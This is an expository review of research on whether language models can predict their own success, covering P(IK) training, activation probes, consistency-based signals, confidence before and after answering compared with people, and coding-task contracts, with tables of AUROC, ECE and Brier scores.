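The confidence that a model writes out depends on which numbers it tends to produce and on the wording of the prompt. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model to predict its own success and reading the prediction directly from the network. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early, large test of this idea at the AI company Anthropic, on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

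"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" measures two kinds of confidence. *P(True)* is the model's confidence after it has answered a question. The model sees the question again with its own answer and chooses between "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is an advance estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly.

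P(True) requires no training. Without examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but it became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

### Training on repeated answers

To train a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each of a set of TriviaQA questions 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers could differ. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an output that produces a probability at the last token of the question, and trained the whole network to predict the labels.

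The repeated labels push the prediction towards the *task success rate*, the share of repeated attempts at one task that succeed. If a share $s$ of the answers to a question is right and the model predicts $p$, the average training penalty is

$$-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = s$. The best prediction for a question with 20 right answers out of 30 is therefore 67%.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

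The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped examples in the prompt would then help it on new subjects, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the extra output.

### Ranking carries over better than calibration

The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on simple arithmetic, passages with a missing word, Python functions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They compared a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on all of these tasks except GSM8K. For these scores, they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

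| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four subjects | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

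The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. Much of that gap probably comes from poor calibration, since the ranking had little room to improve. P(IK) was low for almost all the missing-word passages, and the resulting Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would give.

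Outside trivia, the estimates were mostly too low. Training on more subjects improved the AUROC on GSM8K, but the estimates there went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### Adding helpful text to the prompt

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training had used only bare questions. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, but this rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

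Hints had a similar effect on the maths problems. The more of a correct solution the prompt contained, the higher P(IK) was. Faulty solutions led to lower estimates than correct ones, though they still partly misled the model. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered the estimate.

P(IK) must therefore reflect more than what the model has learned about which topics it is good at. It is less clear whether the estimate is specific to this model. An article that contains the answer makes a question easier for almost any reader, so a good judge of general difficulty would also raise its estimate.

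### Reading a signal from an unmodified model

Training P(IK) changes the entire network, so it is hard to tell how much of the information was there before training. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's activations.

They recorded the activations $h$ in one layer after the model had read a question and before it produced any of the answer. They then let it answer and graded the result. The average activations for questions it got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, define a direction $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

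$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The score is not a probability, so it has an AUROC but no ECE.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They found the direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. For comparison, they asked each model for a verbal advance estimate as a percentage. They also trained a predictor that saw only the text of the question, in the form of a numerical summary from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROCs, averaged here over the six models:

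| Test questions | Probe | Verbal advance estimate | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, so the wording of a trivia question contains much of the information needed to predict success. On the next four sets, the probe was better on average, by a wide margin for cities and arithmetic. The activations evidently contain information that carries over to new subjects and that the text-only predictor lacked.

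Verbal estimates were usually much weaker than the probe's. Several of the smaller models had AUROCs at or very near 0.500 on some sets, the score a model would get by writing the same number for every question. On arithmetic, however, the verbal estimates of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, though the prompt did not offer that option. These questions had some of the lowest probe scores, lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. The probe's direction seems to capture something like confidence, which also affects whether the model attempts an answer.

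The probe failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. The example answers in the prompt contained only a final number, and the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning through a problem may rely on different internal signals.

A probe trained on maths can do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths and programming problems and often got AUROCs above 0.7. However, the probes predicted success less well as models reasoned for longer. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information that the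 first probe missed was still present in the model. Success may also be harder to predict when a model reasons for longer, because more of the outcome depends on steps that the model has not yet taken.

### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for competition maths problems, based on the results of students who had sat the tests. Their probes predicted these ratings from the model's activations better than they predicted how often the model would solve a problem. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

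A predictor can do well using general features of the question, without any information about whether the model knows a particular fact. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such shortcuts. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can learn to give high estimates to science questions. If some questions offer only two options, guessing gets half of them right, so the format alone justifies a higher estimate. Seo and colleagues conclude that existing methods for predicting errors rely heavily on such shortcuts, which work on the benchmark and fail elsewhere.

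One way to isolate self-knowledge is to compare two models on questions that only one of them answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models to predict P(IK). The models had the same size and design but had learned from different data. The first model's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the 650 trivia questions that only it answered correctly, and 40.8% on the 826 that only the second model answered correctly. The second model's average was 47.7% on its own 826 questions and 40.9% on the first model's 650. Each model was more confident about the questions that only it answered correctly, but only by about six percentage points.

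Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with probes in *Masked by Consensus*. In most cases, they could predict a model's success about as well from the activations of a different model reading the same question as from the model's own activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained models to predict, yes or no, whether a named model would answer a question correctly. Ashuach and colleagues say that predictors that learn from past results in this way also match probes on the model itself.

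Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that learned when one model would succeed could usually predict the other's success too. Where the models disagreed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. The models seem to have some private information about whether they can recall a fact, but their success can mostly be predicted without it.

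### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when it trains on its own accuracy. They used ten fairly small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Because each model had to choose an option immediately, the researchers could read the probability it gave to every option. Its *accuracy* on a question was the probability of the correct one. Its *consistency* was a measure of how concentrated the probabilities $q_j$ were across the $M$ options:

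$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} q_j \ln q_j}{\ln M}$$

This is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Before training, the percentages that models wrote in advance to estimate their accuracy had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy (0.04 on average). Yax and colleagues then trained each network, with a probe at its end, to predict the original model's accuracy in advance. The correlation was 0.73 on question categories kept out of training. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a probe. Training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so they were not quite predicting their own accuracy.

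On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On held-out arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same pattern.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, had little in common with the other medical topics. The held-out arithmetic was multiplication by a single digit, which was closer to the training set's single-digit addition and harder multiplication. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency.

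The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to every subject. On science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this did not extend to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer knows after watching the model answer similar questions.

A probe at the end of the network might merely read the option probabilities that the network is about to output. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Its predictions were less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still followed consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, they no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency.

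### Why a consistent wrong answer defeats the signal

Consistency usually goes with accuracy, because a competent model keeps choosing the right answer. It gives no warning when the model keeps choosing the same wrong one. Take three questions with four options each:

| How the model divides its choices | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
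| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

A predictor that follows the consistency of the model's answers gives the first two questions the same estimate, although the model will almost always get the first right and the second wrong. It also ranks the second question above the third, even though the model is far more likely to get the third right.

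Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions had this weakness. They never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions because it consistently chose a wrong option. Some of its largest overestimates were on questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that self-consistent errors do not go away in larger models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A measure based on how much sampled answers vary separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent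 errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse.

Kadavath and colleagues found that variation between samples became a worse guide to success on programming problems as their models got larger. The larger models could solve a problem in several ways, so their answers varied even when they were correct.

### What a low ECE on familiar questions can mean

A predictor can have a low ECE on familiar questions by learning only the success rate in each subject, which anyone could calculate from the model's past results. Suppose a model answers 45 of 50 anatomy questions and 20 of 50 radiology questions correctly, and the predictor gives every anatomy question 90% and every radiology question 40%. Its ECE is zero and its overall AUROC is 0.77, but its AUROC within each subject is 0.5 because every question in that subject gets the same estimate.

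A predictor based on how consistent a model's answers are is more informative about individual questions, but its calibration depends on how often consistent answers are right. Suppose that, on a familiar subject, a model answers 60 of 100 questions consistently and gets 54 of them right. Its answers to the other 40 vary, and it gets 12 right. A predictor that has learned to assign 90% to consistent answers and 30% to varying ones has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.82. On a new subject, the model again answers 60 questions consistently but gets only 36 right, while its results on the other 40 are the same as before. The same predictor now has an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.64, and the drop in accuracy can't be detected from its estimates alone.

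A low ECE on familiar questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Testing on unfamiliar subjects and computing the AUROC separately for each subject are more informative. One can also check whether a predictor based on a different model does just as well, which would suggest that the predictions reflect how difficult the questions are in general rather than what the model itself knows.

The hardest test is whether the estimates can identify errors that the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be impossible using the model alone, since it can be as confident in a false answer as in a correct one. Tan and colleagues had somewhat more success with probes on a model's activations, which separated self-consistent errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from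 different sets. However, these probes read the activations after the model had produced its answer, so they had more information than an advance estimate would.

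## Confidence before and after answering the same questions, in people and models

A model has more information after answering a question than after only reading it, so its confidence should be more accurate afterwards. People tend to judge their performance better once they have done a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do too by giving people and chatbots the same tasks.

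### Predicting a score and looking back on it

In two of the five studies, people and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and Oscars, then estimated how many of their picks would be correct. People got 60.6% of the football winners right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. For nine Oscars, people averaged 3.65 correct picks and estimated 4.29, and ChatGPT averaged 5.20 and estimated 5.83. Gemini, Bard's successor, averaged 6.13 and also estimated 6.13. The chatbots did each task only 9 to 15 times, so small differences are weak evidence.

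The other three studies also asked for a prediction beforehand. Participants did a short practice round with feedback, then predicted their score in the main round before seeing any of that round. They then did the main round without feedback and estimated how many answers they had got right. One task was to guess what 20 quick sketches showed. Another had 22 trivia questions, each asking whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. The last had 30 questions about an unnamed university, whose answers were not online. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study. Each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and the two sets of questions 100 times each.

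| Task | Participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (out of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (out of 22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
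| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| University (out of 30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

On the sketches, ChatGPT's average prediction was as close to its score as people's was to theirs, but after the task it raised its estimate by nearly three. Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20 sketches, even though it had received feedback on five sketches in the practice round. It recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.

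People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, but this did not always make them more accurate. On the trivia questions, their prediction had been about right, and their later estimate of 9.69 was below the 11 they could expect from guessing. The sketches are better evidence that people learned something. The average distance between a person's estimate and their score shrank by 0.59 sketches, from 2.95 to 2.36. Lowering every estimate by the average change of 0.23 could have reduced that distance by at most 0.23, so people must also have corrected their individual errors.

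The chatbots raised their estimates in eight of the ten cases. Their average error grew in six cases, shrank in three and did not clearly change in one. The change in error depended largely on the starting estimate. Claude Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question on both sets of questions. This cut its average error from 2.15 to 1.44 on the trivia, where it had been underconfident, but increased it from 1.08 to 1.50 on the university questions, where its prediction had been close.

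After answering the questions, Claude Haiku lowered its confidence estimates on both sets, and the estimates became more accurate each time. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations, but this overlooks Haiku's adjustments.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how easily an answer comes to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer as they went, which may be another reason. A chatbot that had rated 20 guesses highly and received no feedback might give a high total to match those ratings.

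### Total scores and single answers

Predicting a total score requires only knowing how good one is at that kind of task, but predicting single answers also requires knowing which ones will be wrong. Cash and colleagues scored estimates of the total by the distance between a participant's estimated and actual score. They called this distance calibration error, but it is different from ECE. It is the absolute value of one participant's overconfidence and does not measure discrimination, for which they calculated the AUROC of the ratings for single answers.

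A participant could be good at estimating its total score but bad at judging which of its answers were right, or the reverse. Gemini overestimated its sketch score by more than 13, but its ratings of single guesses had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people. Gemini made so few correct guesses that the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85. On the trivia questions, Haiku's estimate of its total was one of the most accurate, but its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. Gemini had the least accurate estimate of its total and an AUROC of 0.62. People's AUROC was 0.50.

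Participants rated each answer only after giving it. The study therefore can't show whether answering helped anyone to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about confidence in a single answer also mixes two errors that psychologists separate: overestimating one's performance and being too certain of one's beliefs. A student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed makes only the second error. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask people to estimate their total score and to say how certain they are of that estimate.

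### Asking for confidence without the answers

Cash and colleagues' participants predicted their scores without seeing the questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models the questions first. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high school, college and expert level.

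In one format, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the researchers' own method, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, one prompt asked only how many of the ten questions the model could answer, and a separate prompt asked for the answers. They also tried the usual approach of asking for an answer and a confidence rating together. These are the ECEs, averaged here over the nine combinations of subject and level:

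| Model | Answer with confidence | Ten answers, then a total | Total only, answers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

(The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction in ECE compared with the usual approach. Its results for the separate subjects show that this figure belongs to Claude, and that GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

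The last two columns are the fairest comparison because both use totals out of ten. All three models had a lower ECE when they estimated their total without answering the questions. The improvement came mainly from hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o got 38% to 39% right, but its average estimate was 69% after answering and 51% without answering.

On college biology, where Llama and Claude answered about 90% of questions correctly, the method raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.17 for Claude. Lowering every estimate would have the same effect, since it reduces ECE where confidence is too high but increases it where confidence is too low.

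When GPT-4o answered first, its estimates were lower and also varied less with difficulty. Between high school biology and expert chemistry, its accuracy fell by about 57 points. Its estimates fell by 48 points when it gave only a total, but by 30 when it answered first. Xu and colleagues found that the other two models' confidence varied less with difficulty than GPT-4o's.

Some of this evidence is limited. Each estimate covered ten questions, so the subjects with the fewest questions had only about ten estimates each. Xu and colleagues did not report AUROC, and at least one of their ECEs must be wrong. On 100 short factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right, and its average estimate was 78% after answering and 25% without answering. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for the estimates made without answering, but ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy,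 which is 0.11 here.

### Difficulty and assigned personas

People's confidence usually varies less with task difficulty than their performance does. They are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. Xu and colleagues compared their models with published results for people and found that the models' confidence was even less sensitive to difficulty.

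Michael and colleagues tested this with questions whose difficulty they knew exactly. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For guesses within one year, 11 models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

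Michael and colleagues compared models by how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. A score near 0 means that confidence adjusts to difficulty, and a score near 1 means that it hardly changes. Five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. GPT-4o scored 0.60, so the insensitivity to difficulty that Xu and colleagues found may be largely limited to models without extended reasoning.

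Xu and colleagues also asked the models how many questions an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person would answer correctly, and then had the models answer in that role. Estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople, although the models scored about the same in every role. A low estimate may be sensible for real laypeople, but it is a poor forecast of the model's score because a model playing a layperson still has all its knowledge.

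In another test, the prompt assigned the model a race, gender and age. Llama and Claude were underconfident for every group, and less confident when assigned to be women than when assigned to be men, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less.

### Terms borrowed from the psychology of memory

Some later studies recorded confidence both before and after answering for every question, and named the two measures after ideas in psychology. A *feeling of knowing* is a person's sense that they know an answer they have not recalled. Psychologists often test it by checking whether the person can later recognise the answer. A *judgement of learning* is normally a person's prediction, made while studying, of whether they will remember the material later.

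Kale and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) both call the advance estimate a "feeling of knowing" and after-the-fact confidence a "judgement of learning". The second term fits poorly because the model has not studied anything and faces no later memory test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists cognitive abilities for testing AI systems, defines judgements of learning in the usual way, as monitoring one's progress with new information. It treats estimating whether a response is correct as a separate ability.

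### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model gave an advance estimate, attempted the problem with written reasoning, and then rated its confidence in the answer. For the final rating, Kale instructed the model not to solve the problem again but to "reflect on your confidence in the correctness of your answer".

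| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
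| | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.456 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude improved most on maths, where its AUROC rose from chance to 0.791 and its ECE and Brier score both fell. Of the six changes in AUROC, this is the only one whose 95% intervals do not overlap. On trivia, ECE barely changed for either model. On logic, GPT-5.4's ECE fell by almost 0.2 while its AUROC stayed about the same, so its probabilities moved closer to its actual accuracy overall but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

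The improvement on maths may be partly due to Kale's 450-token cap on the models' output, which is short for a worked solution to a hard problem. If the cap cut some solutions off before the answer, the models could recognise those failures without judging the mathematics. Kale does not report how many solutions were cut off, or how many problems the models solved.

Claude got worse on logic by all three measures. Kale suggests that long reasoning can sometimes produce false certainty. However, the rise in ECE is missing from another of Kale's papers, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, which came out in July 2026 and covers the same two models. Of the 24 ECEs and AUROCs that the two papers have in common, 22 agree to two decimal places, even though the papers describe different sets of questions. One exception is Claude's ECE after solving the logic problems, which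 is 0.27 in the July paper, so there Claude improved. (The other is GPT-5.4's ECE before solving them, which is 0.38 there.)

Claude's Brier score of 0.456 suggests that the ECE of 0.47 in *Beyond Calibration* is correct. The uncertainty term of a Brier score is at most 0.25, so miscalibration must account for at least 0.206 of Claude's score. The square root of 0.206 is about 0.45, which is close to 0.47. An ECE of 0.27 would be possible only if Claude's confidence was badly wrong on some puzzles and nearly perfect on the rest.

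Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. When a model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, its confidence averaged 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, both higher than for the other types. Seeing the finished answer lowered the model's confidence only slightly in these cases. Confidence was lowest when the model had the facts it needed but reasoned badly.

### Local knowledge in Marathi

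To see whether these results depend on English, Kale translated all the questions into Marathi, a language of western India. ECE changed little, by between -0.016 and +0.051. Kale then had three native speakers write 201 new questions about local events reported by Marathi news outlets, such as which city a regional politician visited in 2023.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
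|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Claude's ECE before answering the local questions was more than five times as high as for English trivia, and GPT-5.4's was more than twice as high. Part of the increase may reflect the models knowing fewer of the answers, since an overconfident model's ECE rises when its accuracy falls. AUROC is less affected by accuracy, and both models' AUROCs before answering were close to chance, so they could barely tell which local questions they would get right.

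Answering helped both models on the local questions, unlike on English trivia. A missing local fact may not lower a model's confidence until the model tries to produce an answer. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to local knowledge alone.

### Why the studies disagree

Many models in the two 2025 studies were more overconfident after answering, while Kale found that confidence stated after answering was usually more informative. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2025 studies compared how close estimates made before and after answering came to the actual score. Neither study compared AUROC before and after, so neither could have detected an improvement in discrimination like Claude's on maths.

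Whether a model's confidence judgments improve after it answers can depend on the score used. Cao and colleagues asked nine models for their confidence before and after they attempted 100 problems involving text, code and images. After answering, Google's Gemma 4 improved on AUROC, from 0.534 to 0.655, but got worse on ECE, from 0.466 to 0.518. Gemini 3 Flash got worse on both, with its AUROC falling from 0.818 to 0.737 and its ECE rising from 0.465 to 0.528. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE improved slightly, from 0.132 to 0.112.

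The choice of metric cannot fully explain the different results, because Kale also found lower ECEs after answering, while all three of Xu and colleagues' models had a higher ECE when they answered first. In the July paper, Kale tested five open models on factual questions, logic and maths. ECE fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject and stayed the same in the other, with an average drop of 0.04. AUROC rose in all 15, also by 0.04 on average.

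The age of the models does not explain this difference either. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Kale's open models, came out only three months after the Llama 3 70B that Xu and colleagues tested, and its ECE was lower after answering than before in all three subjects. The ECE of Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, rose after answering.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks differed in how much they gave a model to check. A model that guesses at a sketch or chooses between options has little to review, whereas Kale's models wrote out their reasoning. Coding agents can also run tests on their work. The explanation fits the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude, whose ECEs changed much more on maths and logic than on trivia, but not those for the five open models, which improved at least as much on factual questions.

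How the researchers presented the answer may also matter. Cash and colleagues' chatbots reviewed their own replies in a continuing conversation, while Kale pasted the answer into a new prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this difference by placing the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. If models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, as the title suggests, Cash and colleagues' conversations would have encouraged overconfidence more than Kale's prompts did.

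Confidence before answering can differ from confidence afterwards, even when the questions and prompts are identical. *CALIBER* treats the first as an estimate of the chance of solving a problem and the second as an estimate of the chance that one particular answer is correct. Each may therefore contain information the other lacks. When Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on both estimates, its AUROC was 0.834 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.818 for the better single estimate, and 0.699 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.655. With 100 problems, gains this small are only suggestive.

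Confidence measured after answering can't help in deciding whether to attempt a task, because it requires the attempt. In the July paper, Kale tried to get some of its benefit before the model answers. For each open model, Kale trained a probe on the activations after the answer to estimate whether the answer was right, then trained a second predictor to reproduce those estimates from the activations before the answer. The table compares both with an ordinary probe, which also used the activations before the answer but was trained directly on whether the answers were right.

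| Predictor | ECE, facts | ECE, logic | ECE, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, before the answer | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Predictor trained on the later probe, before the answer | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |

The second predictor closed between half and two thirds of the gap in ECE. It may have done better because it was trained on graded probabilities. With only 600 training examples per subject, a probe trained on right and wrong labels can easily give estimates that are too extreme. The second predictor cannot have learned to spot slips in the answers, because they did not exist yet.

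## Coding tasks offered as contracts that a model may accept or decline

An advance estimate is most useful for deciding whether to attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (ICLR 2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested both the estimates and the decisions. They first collected estimates on Python tasks, then offered such tasks as paid contracts that a model could accept or decline.

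### Predicting success on 1,140 tasks

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model writes a Python function to match a description. Barkan and colleagues showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked for its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. The model had to reply with only a percentage. To encourage careful estimates without mentioning overconfidence, the researchers warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

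Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks to see whether more capable models predicted better. In Anthropic's Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC appeared to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models from Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's GPT family. Neither the Llama nor the GPT family showed a trend in either measure.

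Barkan and colleagues do not report ECE or explain why they left it out. It would probably have added little, because when a model is overconfident in nearly every bin, its ECE is close to its overconfidence. Overconfidence and AUROC also measure separate problems, and in a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), the same researchers calculated how much money each problem costs a model. They simulated contracts that paid a dollar for a success and cost a dollar for a failure, and weighted the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

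If GPT-4.1 accepted every contract it gave at least a 50% chance of success, it would accept all of them and earn nothing. With the most profitable cut-off, which the researchers chose in hindsight, it would earn about 10 cents per contract. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents. Overconfidence therefore cost GPT-4.1 about 10 cents per contract, and weak discrimination cost it the other 40.

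When half the contracts are solvable, the average profit in dollars is

$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{solvable}} - a_{\text{unsolvable}})$$

where $a_{\text{solvable}}$ is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and $a_{\text{unsolvable}}$ is the share of unsolvable ones. A profit of 10 cents means that the two shares differ by 20 percentage points. The model might, for instance, accept 60% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones.

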